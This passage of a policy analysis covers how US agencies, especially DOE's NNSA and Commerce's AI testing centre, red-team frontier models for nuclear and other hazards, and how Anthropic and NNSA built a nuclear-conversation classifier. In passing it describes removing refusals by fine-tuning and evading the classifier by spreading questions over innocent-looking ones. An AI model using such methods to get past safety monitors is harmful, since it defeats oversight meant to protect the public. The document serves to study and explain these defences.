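Stanford's tracker stopped too early to judge the July claim, but under its rules section 4.1(b) might have earned "in progress", or possibly "not verifiably implemented". The researchers marked a task "implemented" only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. For the neighbouring duty on AI guidelines, they could list a request for public comment, a workshop and several draft documents from NIST. For section 4.1(b) there was DOE's web page, which shows that testbeds existed and that some red-teaming was going on.

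### Two meanings of "completed"

The White House's claim is quite likely true if it means that DOE did what the order literally required by July 26. An unpublished plan and some reuse of existing tools would have met the requirement, and DOE was already red-teaming models. Officials had good reason to meet such an easy deadline, and nobody has produced evidence that they missed it.

A reader of the announcement would probably also take "developed and expanded" to mean that the government could test models in July 2024 in ways it could not in October 2023. That may be true, but the public evidence for it is poor, consisting of a general statement from the White House and a web page mainly about computer hardware.

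Secrecy explains part of the gap, but DOE could have said that a tool existed, which laboratory had built it and which hazard it covered. In April the department had given the name, budget and laboratory of a project to speed up environmental reviews. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for DOE's silence about nuclear tools, but a poor one for its silence about energy, because the department publicly named its grid testbeds in 2026.

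## Which agency tests models for which danger?

Section 4.1(b) of Executive Order 14110 required DOE to build tools for all six hazards, but the order did not make DOE the government's only tester. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST in 2023 to evaluate advanced models as well. DOE and AISI would need the same unreleased models from the same few companies, and both planned to test them on biology and chemistry. In the summer of 2024, the two departments divided the work in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how agencies plan to cooperate.

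### The agreement between DOE and Commerce

Geraldine Richmond, an under secretary at the Department of Energy (DOE), signed the department's *Memorandum of Understanding* on July 22, 2024, four days before DOE's testing plan was due. Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA, also signed, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, signed for Commerce on August 22.

DOE said it intended to lead classified and unclassified evaluations of AI models for nuclear and radiological threats. It would also perform classified and unclassified evaluations for chemical and biological threats, before and after companies released their models. Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations of other risks to national security, public safety, the economy and society. These included chemical, biological and cyber threats, models that act autonomously, and loss of human control.

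Commerce also took on negotiating with AI companies for access to their models, both for itself and for DOE. Neither department could demand a model, but companies would have only one negotiator to deal with. For example, if a company agreed to let the government test a new model before release, AISI's staff could question it about toxic chemicals using published science, while weapons specialists questioned a copy on one of DOE's classified computers. If the specialists found something alarming, DOE would brief Commerce officials who had the right clearances and a need to know.

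Responsibility for chemical and biological tests was less clearly divided. Commerce led the unclassified tests, though DOE could also perform some. DOE would perform the classified tests, but the memorandum did not name a leader for them. It did not assign critical infrastructure or energy security to either department, although both are on the order's list of six hazards. It did not assign nonproliferation either, though that presumably fell under nuclear threats.

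DOE also offered to tell Commerce about testbeds suitable for this work, including "classified cloud-based testbeds", and to do its best to accommodate requests to use them. The mention of classified testbeds is some of the better evidence that DOE had suitable computers for secret model tests around the July deadline, or expected to have them soon. It is weaker evidence that section 4.1(b) produced them. The memorandum's summary of the 2023 order includes Commerce's duty to help provide testing environments and both departments' work on privacy technology, but omits DOE's duty to build evaluation tools.

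The departments announced the agreement on October 30, 2024, the order's first anniversary, in almost identical press releases. According to the Department of Energy's release, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the agreement let DOE and its laboratories lend their expertise to AISI and NIST, but in the Commerce Department's version, AISI and NIST were lending theirs to DOE.

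### Is the memorandum still in force?

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and transfers no money. Each department pays its own costs, and all work under the memorandum depends on available funds and staff. The memorandum lasts five years from the last signature, so it should expire in August 2029. The departments can agree to end it earlier, and either can withdraw with at least 30 days' notice.

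The memorandum is probably still formally in force. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not end it automatically, because DOE signed it under the 1977 law that created the department, and Commerce signed it under the statutes that govern NIST. Neither department appears to have announced its withdrawal or confirmed that the agreement still stands.

Even then, little might be happening under the agreement, because either department could stop cooperating without giving notice. Its named coordinators were Helena Fu at DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies and Elizabeth Kelly at AISI, and both offices have since changed their names. DOE and NIST still work together in other ways. In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme for applying AI to science and national security (NIST, 2026), but that programme uses AI rather than testing it for hazards.

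### NSM-25 makes the division an instruction

On October 24, 2024, six days before the departments announced their agreement, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), known as NSM-25. It made much of the voluntary division of testing a presidential directive. AISI became the government's primary point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. It was to lead unclassified testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and autonomy, but "not including nuclear risk", which Biden assigned to DOE.

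Biden also filled a gap in the earlier agreement by giving classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency. DOE, mainly through NNSA, received the classified nuclear and radiological testing. DOE, Homeland Security and AISI were to draw up a joint roadmap for classified tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

Biden also required any agency that tested a model to share its findings with AISI, part of the Commerce Department, within 30 days, subject to the protections for classified information. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would be the main channel for telling the developer, even if a nuclear weapons laboratory had found the danger.

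DOE's main testing deadlines all fell after Biden left office.

| Days after October 24, 2024 | Date | DOE's task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | February 21, 2025 | Seek to develop the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| 210 | May 22, 2025 | Coordinate with Homeland Security and AISI on a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
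| 270 | July 21, 2025 | Send the president a first annual assessment of the nuclear and radiological results, and set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

Trump took office on January 20, 2025, 88 days after NSM-25 was issued. The earliest deadline was a month away, so the Biden administration could start the work, but every deadline fell after it left office. The deadlines still applied to Trump's officials because revoking the 2023 order did not revoke NSM-25, which remained in effect until Trump replaced it in June 2026. NSM-25 required DOE to report to the president rather than the public, so outsiders may not know whether officials met the deadlines.

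### The TRAINS taskforce

AISI brought the agencies together on November 20, 2024, in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way to carry out NSM-25. AISI chaired the taskforce, and the other founding members came from the Defense Department (including NSA), DOE, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

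DOE brought ten of its 17 laboratories into the U.S. AI Safety Institute's taskforce. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists them as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. They include all three NNSA laboratories, so the taskforce included the people best able to judge models' answers about nuclear weapons.

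The taskforce's members were to develop new tests, assess risks and hold red-teaming exercises together. The subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The order had mentioned critical infrastructure, but the DOE-Commerce agreement did not assign anyone to lead on it. The taskforce at least gave the agencies a way to work on it together.

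By May 2026, TRAINS included participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. The size of the increase depends on whether NSA is counted separately from the Defense Department, as the original announcement sometimes does. NIST does not name the new members, and the increase in membership does not show how many tests the taskforce has run.

### From AISI to CAISI, and the companies' agreements

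In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new set of tasks. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists them. CAISI would remain industry's primary contact and conduct unclassified evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also evaluate American and foreign AI systems, make voluntary agreements with companies, develop tests with other agencies, and promote American dominance of international AI standards.

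Dropping "safety" from the institute's name signalled a change of emphasis, but the institute kept its testing role. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the renamed institute as continuing its core mission and credited bipartisan support.

In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks as those Lutnick set in 2025.

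The centre gets models through voluntary agreements with their developers. AISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, the same month Commerce signed the memorandum with DOE. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

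According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened guardrails or none. The 2023 order had given DOE no right to demand such versions. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which nuclear specialists would need.

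The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that not every frontier company had signed an agreement. A developer that doesn't sign can withhold its unreleased models from CAISI and from any DOE laboratory that relies on CAISI for access.

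### What the DOE laboratories do in these tests

NIST has published little about the laboratories' part in CAISI's evaluations. In the May 2026 announcement, it wrote that evaluators "from across government" may take part and that they regularly provide feedback through TRAINS. It did not name DOE or any laboratory, or break down the 40 evaluations by hazard.

A month after the TRAINS taskforce began, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) announced that it had joined and named two representatives. Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, expected the taskforce to let experts evaluate models before deployment and determine whether people could use them for harm. Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's work on generative AI, wanted to explore the strengths and weaknesses of new models to help decide which safeguards they needed. The announcement did not describe any completed tests.

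Judging from the 2024 memorandum and the later company agreements, the most likely arrangement is that CAISI obtains a model and laboratory specialists write questions and assess answers in their own subjects. For nuclear weapons, DOE would run the test itself on an approved computer. Fu told Congress that NNSA was also dealing with companies directly by 2023. NIST's announcement does not specify how many of CAISI's 40 evaluations involved a DOE laboratory.

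Commerce does not always need DOE, even for a subject on DOE's list. The government chose chemistry for its first benchmark under a partnership with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes Scale and CAISSI developing the test and does not mention DOE.

### The division in December 2026

Trump's policies have made the division of responsibility between agencies less clear. According to the House Science Committee, his AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including nuclear and radiological risks. At the time, NSM-25 still reserved the lead on nuclear risk for DOE. The two policies are compatible if CAISI coordinates the whole programme and DOE does the nuclear part. CAISI could hardly do that part alone, because the law on Restricted Data did not change.

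In June 2026 Trump moved some of the authority over cyber testing to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can then volunteer to give the government early access. The Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the design of the scheme, with Commerce only as a consultant. The order does not name DOE. Drafters added Commerce after a version from May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

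The White House finished the voluntary scheme in early August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Additional senior officials now have a say in AI security, while the public has less information about who decides what.

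Three days after signing Order 14409, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its public text does not assign anyone to test AI models for nuclear dangers. Trump also called for a classified annex, which might assign that work. The table shows the publicly known division of testing among agencies.

| Danger | Arrangement in late 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
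|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE led classified and unclassified tests | Probably still DOE in practice, with CAISSI as overall coordinator |
| Chemical and biological, unclassified | AISI led; DOE could also perform tests | CAISSI leads |
| Chemical and biological, classified | DOE, Homeland Security and AISI were to plan the work | No publicly named leader |
| Cyber, unclassified | AISI led | CAISSI leads |
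| Cyber, classified | NSA | NSA decides which models are covered; other agencies help run the process |
| Critical infrastructure and energy security | A TRAINS subject, with no named leader for model tests | No publicly named leader, though DOE has its own grid testbeds |
| Autonomy and loss of control | AISI led unclassified tests | Not among the examples in CAISSI's list of risks |

### One civilian front door, or testing inside a nuclear agency?

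A company's unreleased model may be its most valuable property, so the company will want strict rules on who can hold a copy and what they can publish. With a single civilian contact, it can negotiate those rules once instead of separately with DOE, NSA and Homeland Security. Since testing is voluntary, a company facing three negotiations might decline. One office that receives all the results can also notice that a model is improving at biology and hacking at the same time, which separate specialist agencies might miss.

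A civilian tester can also tell the public more, at least in principle. In June 2026 unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the reported pause with two White House officials and argued that public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI would become more important. CAISI still publishes some of its work. Its website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user.

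The reported pause also suggests a weakness in having all the companies deal with one small office, because an administration can interrupt much of the testing or reporting with one instruction to that office. Lutnick could rename and redirect AISI by his own decision, whereas NNSA was established by statute.

Routing models through Commerce can also cause delays. Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners; the May draft had allowed up to 90, according to BGR. That window is for cyber testing, but a nuclear test could face similar time pressure. If Commerce took ten days to arrange a secure transfer to a weapons laboratory, a third of a 30-day window would be gone before testing began. Sending copies to several laboratories also increases the number of places from which a model could be stolen. The Congressional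 Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. That risk applies whichever agency holds the details.

The main reasons to test models inside a nuclear agency are DOE's weapons specialists and its authority over Restricted Data. A civilian office would have to recreate part of a weapons laboratory to run the same test. This argument is close to decisive for nuclear danger but much weaker for chemical and biological danger.

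Critics of secret testing can fairly ask who checks the specialists. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Order 14409 lets NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Liu would have independent federally funded research centres assess the models and leave the final decision to agencies with the necessary clearances. The same objection applies to NNSA if the same people write the questions, hold the answers and grade the model. DOE could partly address it by having either Los Alamos or Livermore review the other's tests, since both employ nuclear weapons designers, but outsiders would still have to trust DOE that the review took place.

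Secrecy can also make a problem harder to fix. If a model gives an accurate classified detail about a weapon, DOE may be unable to tell the developer exactly what the model revealed, and the developer might have to build a guardrail from a vague description. Giving security clearances to a few of the developer's employees would help, but probably not enough to let a whole engineering team work on the problem.

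An agency that makes nuclear weapons could also alarm other governments by studying how AI helps people make biological ones, even if its purpose is defensive. To address this risk, NSM-25 required the roadmap for chemical and biological tests to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development. Having a civilian agency lead these tests reduces that suspicion, and has little downside where the tests don't need secret information.

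The 2024 division of work sensibly followed these differences, with Commerce obtaining the models and DOE testing them where secret nuclear knowledge was essential. This arrangement depended on DOE reporting its findings back to Commerce, and the requirement to do so within 30 days ended when NSM-25 did. The public text of NSPM-11 does not replace that requirement.

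## How are models tested for nuclear and radiological danger?

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, put DOE in charge of testing models for nuclear and radiological danger, mainly through NNSA. NNSA has published very little about this testing. Most of the public information comes from Anthropic, which has let NNSA test its Claude models on classified computers since 2024.

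### Why the examiners can't explain the marks

If a model gives a correct and dangerous answer about weapon design, NNSA may be unable to tell the developer which sentence to block, because confirming that the sentence is correct can reveal Restricted Data. The internet might contain a dozen conflicting versions of the sentence, and an expert who identifies the correct one makes it far more useful to a bomb-maker.

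Pointing out wrong answers has a similar effect, because someone who learns that nine of ten versions are wrong has good reason to trust the tenth. Even detailed scores could reveal sensitive information by showing which topics a model has learned correctly from public sources. NNSA therefore has to remove detail from its results before anyone without a clearance sees them. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic wrote that NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance".

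The law defines Restricted Data by subject matter, so a model might produce some without having seen a classified document, by combining public facts correctly. NSM-25 seems to account for this possibility, since it directs DOE to advise the president on any steps needed to prevent the "unauthorized disclosure of restricted data". It does not explain what those steps might be for a model that millions of people already use.

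Anthropic, the developer, also has to keep its users' data confidential, so it can't simply give NNSA their conversations to show what people ask about nuclear weapons.

### The tests that NSM-25 called for

Section 3.3(f)(iii) of the White House memorandum NSM-25 is the most detailed public description of how the government meant to test models for nuclear danger. DOE only had to "seek to develop" a way to run these tests quickly and systematically, and companies could still refuse to take part. But the memorandum filled several gaps in section 4.1(b) of the 2023 order, which had required tools without requiring anyone to use them, update them or report the results.

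DOE needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests. Staff can use published science in unclassified tests and discuss everything with the developer, while classified tests also let them use Restricted Data and secret information about threats. With that information, they might be able to focus on testing whether a model solves problems that a group seeking a bomb has failed to solve.

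DOE also had to create automated evaluations and update them regularly. NNSA could run a stored set of questions on each new model, have a program mark the answers, and see whether newer models do better than older ones. A fixed test can't follow up a half-correct answer, so NSM-25 also called for an interface for "human-led red-teaming", through which weapons experts could question a model at length.

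DOE also had to set up the "technical and legal tooling" to move private, open-weight and government models into its facilities quickly and securely. This requirement was probably harder to meet. For a company's private model, engineers have to get a copy running on a classified machine, and lawyers have to settle who may use it and what happens to it afterwards. Open-weight models pose much less of a legal problem because anyone can download them.

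The evaluations had to cover largely unmodified models and, "as appropriate", models with fine-tuning or other changes that could improve their performance. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of examples. Someone who obtains a model's weights can use it to remove the model's refusals or teach it more about a subject, so a test without fine-tuning may understate the danger. But if NNSA fine-tuned a model on Restricted Data, the model might give better answers than any terrorist's version could, and the result would be a poor measure of the risk to the public. Fine-tuning on published technical papers would be a fairer test.

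NNSA had to finish its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it "at an appropriate classification level", so the 30 days would start only after the transfer. If installing a model on a classified computer took four months and testing it took three weeks, DOE would meet the deadline, even if the public had been using the model throughout.

DOE's yearly assessment for the president had to summarize the findings on each model, recommend any corrective action, and state whether the testing methods were adequate. The last requirement was good because a reassuring result from a poor test is worse than no result, although NNSA would be judging its own methods.

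### NNSA's red-teaming of Claude

NNSA had begun testing a model before Biden issued the memorandum. In November 2024 Anthropic disclosed that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The testers worked in a top secret environment, looking for ways to misuse the model, including for weapons development. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment. The company prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The pilot was to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

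When the White House announced on July 26, 2024, that DOE was evaluating models for national security risks, NNSA had been testing at least one model for about three months. The announcement was vague, but DOE had begun testing for nuclear risk before the July deadline.

NNSA may also have seen the project as part of its work under the order. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA counterterrorism official, told Axios about testing AI's "ability to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks", which is very close to the language of section 4.1(b). But the order didn't necessarily cause the testing, since Fu had told Congress in December 2023 that NNSA was already analysing models' outputs with industry. The order may have sped up something officials wanted to do anyway.

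The pilot was slow by the standard of NSM-25. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA was still testing it in November. Results that arrive after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it, though they can help the developer with its next model.

Anthropic withheld the findings, citing their sensitivity, but planned to share what it had learned with scientific laboratories and other organizations. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicize the test itself. A week earlier it had launched a partnership with AWS and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to intelligence agencies, and testing Claude for safety in a top secret environment showed those agencies that it could run there.

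Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that after testing the first models, NNSA red-teamed "successive Claude models in their secure cloud environment" and gave the company feedback, according to *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Briefly's digest of the article.

Anthropic's system cards provide only limited evidence of continued testing. The card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, and the one for Opus 4.6, published nine months later, have almost the same paragraph on nuclear risk. Both date the formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024, two months before the red-teaming began. Both also state that Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and doesn't publish NNSA's results. Neither paragraph states that NNSA tested that particular model, or that it did so before release. By contrast, both cards give scores for many of the biology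 tests.

### A classifier built from a list that NNSA could share

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began work on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compares it to a spam filter.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how Anthropic and NNSA developed a classifier to flag conversations that might concern nuclear weapons development. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to list signs that distinguish such conversations from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and, starting from examples that NNSA supplied, generated hundreds of artificial prompts,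 some concerning and some harmless. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. This did not require NNSA to read customers' conversations or Anthropic to see the secret reasons behind the items on the list.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

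The classifier missed 5.2% of concerning prompts and was wrong on 3.8% of all prompts. If those misses were its only errors, concerning prompts made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). A classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would then have scored 73%, so 96.2% is good but less striking than it sounds. In a set of 300 prompts, the classifier would have missed about 11 of 219 concerning ones.

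The perfect score on harmless prompts is less certain, because there were only about 80 of them. With no errors in 80 prompts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate that high would matter a great deal in practice, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. If 100 out of a million such conversations were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them at the published detection rate. If it also wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, reviewers would have to find those 95 among roughly 10,000 false alarms.

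The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic corrected this by adding a second step that summarizes several flagged conversations together, so that the context shows they are harmless. The company didn't publish an error rate for real traffic.

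Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. The only example it gives is of its own red team, whose members sent deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. That was a fair blind test of the software, but nobody was trying to build a weapon. Anthropic also acknowledged that its artificial prompts were clear examples, while real conversations are often ambiguous. A careful adversary would presumably try to keep their conversations ambiguous, for instance by spreading questions over many innocent-looking ones.

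Secrecy limits the classifier in another way. If a line of questioning is dangerous for a reason that NNSA can't share even in disguised form, it won't be on the list, and the classifier will probably miss it. The test would not reveal the gap, because its prompts were also based on what NNSA was willing to share. The classifier also screens only conversations that pass through Anthropic's systems, so it offers no protection when someone runs a downloaded open-weight model on a private computer.

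Even so, this comes much closer to the guardrails that section 4.1(b) required than anything DOE had shown by July 2024. It is a working product that draws on NNSA's knowledge, and a company has installed it. It appeared seven months after Trump rescinded the order, so the collaboration did not depend on the order staying in force.

### Other developers

Anthropic offered to share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, so that others could build similar classifiers with NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced such a classifier.

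Amazon instead hired a private firm, Nemesys Insights, to test its Nova models for nuclear and radiological risks, as *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes. The firm's experts first red-teamed the models on how a non-state group might acquire or use illicit nuclear or radioactive materials. They then ran a set of test prompts and conducted uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. A company can therefore get some nuclear testing without NNSA, though a private firm could not lawfully give the company an answer key containing Restricted Data.

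NNSA (2025) announced in August that Los Alamos was using OpenAI's reasoning models to speed up national security research. The models ran on Venado, an NNSA computer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. This shows that a second company's private models could be installed on a classified NNSA computer, but not that anyone there tested them for dangerous answers. The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026 also allow for classified testing, but NIST has not said whether NNSA has examined any of their models.

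### Which parts of the specification exist?

The day after Biden issued NSM-25, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) announced that NNSA would lead the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The department made nearly the same statement in *AI*, its 2025 web page on national security. Most of that page concerns NNSA's own use of AI, for example to speed up the development of nuclear weapons, so NNSA both uses the technology and tests it.

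The table compares the specification in NSM-25 with the public evidence.

| What NSM-25 called for | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classified test infrastructure | Good: NNSA tested Claude in a top secret environment from April 2024 |
| Unclassified test infrastructure | No public description |
| Automated evaluations, regularly updated | Slight: NNSA gives Anthropic "metrics", which suggests scored tests |
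| An interface for human red-teaming | Indirect: NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year, so they had some means of doing it |
| Ways to move models in | Good for Anthropic's models; OpenAI's reached Venado, for research |
| Tests with fine-tuning | None |
| First results within 30 days | None |
| Yearly assessment for the president | None, though DOE would not have had to publish it |

Most of the details missing from the public record are ones that would be expected to be secret, so their absence doesn't show that DOE failed to do the work. But they include the features that would make the testing fast and repeatable. The public evidence establishes that a few experts did useful work by questioning one company's model for months, but not that NNSA can produce a comparable result for any new model in 30 days.

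NNSA has continued to add classified computing. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud it had set up with AWS for Secret-level Restricted Data. This cloud would be a natural place to test models, but NNSA presented it as a milestone in its digital modernization.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

At the end of February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that Anthropic had refused to drop its rules against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and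 uses of Anthropic technology".

Whether an order like this should cover hazard testing is debatable. A specialist who tests whether Claude will give bomb-making advice isn't relying on it to do the government's work. But NNSA still needs a copy of the model and some agreement with the company, and DOE's review covered contracts as well as uses.

Removing Claude from government computers protects agencies from depending on a supplier that the president distrusts, but it does nothing about the danger NNSA was testing for, that a member of the public might get weapons advice from Claude. If NNSA stopped testing, Anthropic could keep running its classifier, but nobody could update the list of warning signs from new classified tests. Anthropic had also just confirmed in its February system card that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own, so later Claude models might get no specialist nuclear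 testing unless another tester took over.

DOE does not appear to have announced the outcome of its review, although the six months ended in late August. Agencies seem to have applied the order unevenly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in June, so at least some intelligence staff had been using an Anthropic model almost four months after the order. The dispute continued at the end of June, when a video accompanying *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) carried a headline about Anthropic losing a bid to block the Pentagon's designation. NNSA may have had an exception for safety testing, but no official has confirmed one.

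The system card that Anthropic published in June for Mythos 5 doesn't settle the matter. Its summary of risk findings has headings for autonomy and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for nuclear weapons. The omission is more likely due to an earlier change in Anthropic's policy on which risks it assesses than to the dispute. The February card had grouped chemical and biological dangers with radiological and nuclear ones, while *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the new policy, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

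NSM-25 had required DOE to keep testing AI models for nuclear risks regardless of what happened to any one company. Trump replaced it on June 5, in the middle of the phase-out, and the public text of its successor doesn't assign this testing to anyone.

### How much can testers learn without secrets?

Tests that don't need Restricted Data would help if nuclear testing depends on one secretive agency and the goodwill between it and each developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that testers can learn a good deal from such tests. In 2025 the Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed how a model might help someone attack civilian nuclear sites. They concluded that testers could avoid much of the secrecy problem by looking at the protection of nuclear facilities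 and materials, which matters before anyone has a weapon.

The experts considered the most severe outcomes to be theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that harms people and the environment. A plant guards against both with several independent layers of protection, which are strictest for the most dangerous material. These measures work partly because outsiders don't know the details. The Forum is concerned that a model could collect scattered public information about a site and its staff and infer what the operator meant to keep private. A model might also help someone plan an attack or deceive employees. The Forum calls these possibilities preliminary and thinks AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones.

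A tester could study some of this without secret information. For example, a laboratory could invent a nuclear plant, scatter facts about its layout through hundreds of made-up documents, and measure how much of the layout a model reconstructs. The laboratory could publish the scores and let other researchers repeat the test. In January 2026 the Forum still listed unclassified evaluations of this general kind as future work.

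The Forum also argues that the main obstacle for a malicious group is getting nuclear material, not learning how to use it, so securing facilities better may do more good than testing models for dangerous knowledge. The argument has some merit, because the original science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old, as Briefly's digest of the WIRED article notes, and a group without material can't build a bomb even with a chatbot's help. The conclusion also suits the Forum's members, since it puts more of the burden on the operators of nuclear plants and less on AI companies.

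The argument is weaker for governments. A state that has a reactor or an enrichment plant may be able to make its own material, and good technical advice might save it years. This is presumably why section 4.1(b) listed nonproliferation as well as nuclear threats. Tests about guarding civilian facilities would not show whether a model gives such advice correctly, or whether it can work out a fact about weapon design that the government keeps secret. They would also miss part of the radiological danger, because hospitals and factories keep radioactive sources, usually under much lighter security than a nuclear plant has.

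Secrecy also limits the Frontier Model Forum's approach. The Forum acknowledges that much of the important information about a site's weaknesses and the threats it faces is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for AI companies to design good tests or decide what score should worry them. A model's success with an invented plant is a reason for concern, but someone who knows how real plants are guarded has to judge how far the result applies to them. The Forum also promises on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page to release material only after expert review, because a paper on AI and nuclear threats could itself give people dangerous ideas.

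## What was done about chemical and biological danger?

Section 4.1(b) of Executive Order 14110 listed chemical and biological hazards alongside nuclear ones. But much of what an expert needs to judge a model's answer about the chemical and biological ones is in journals and textbooks, so universities, companies and several agencies could all write tests. DOE was one of several testers, and Commerce led the unclassified work.

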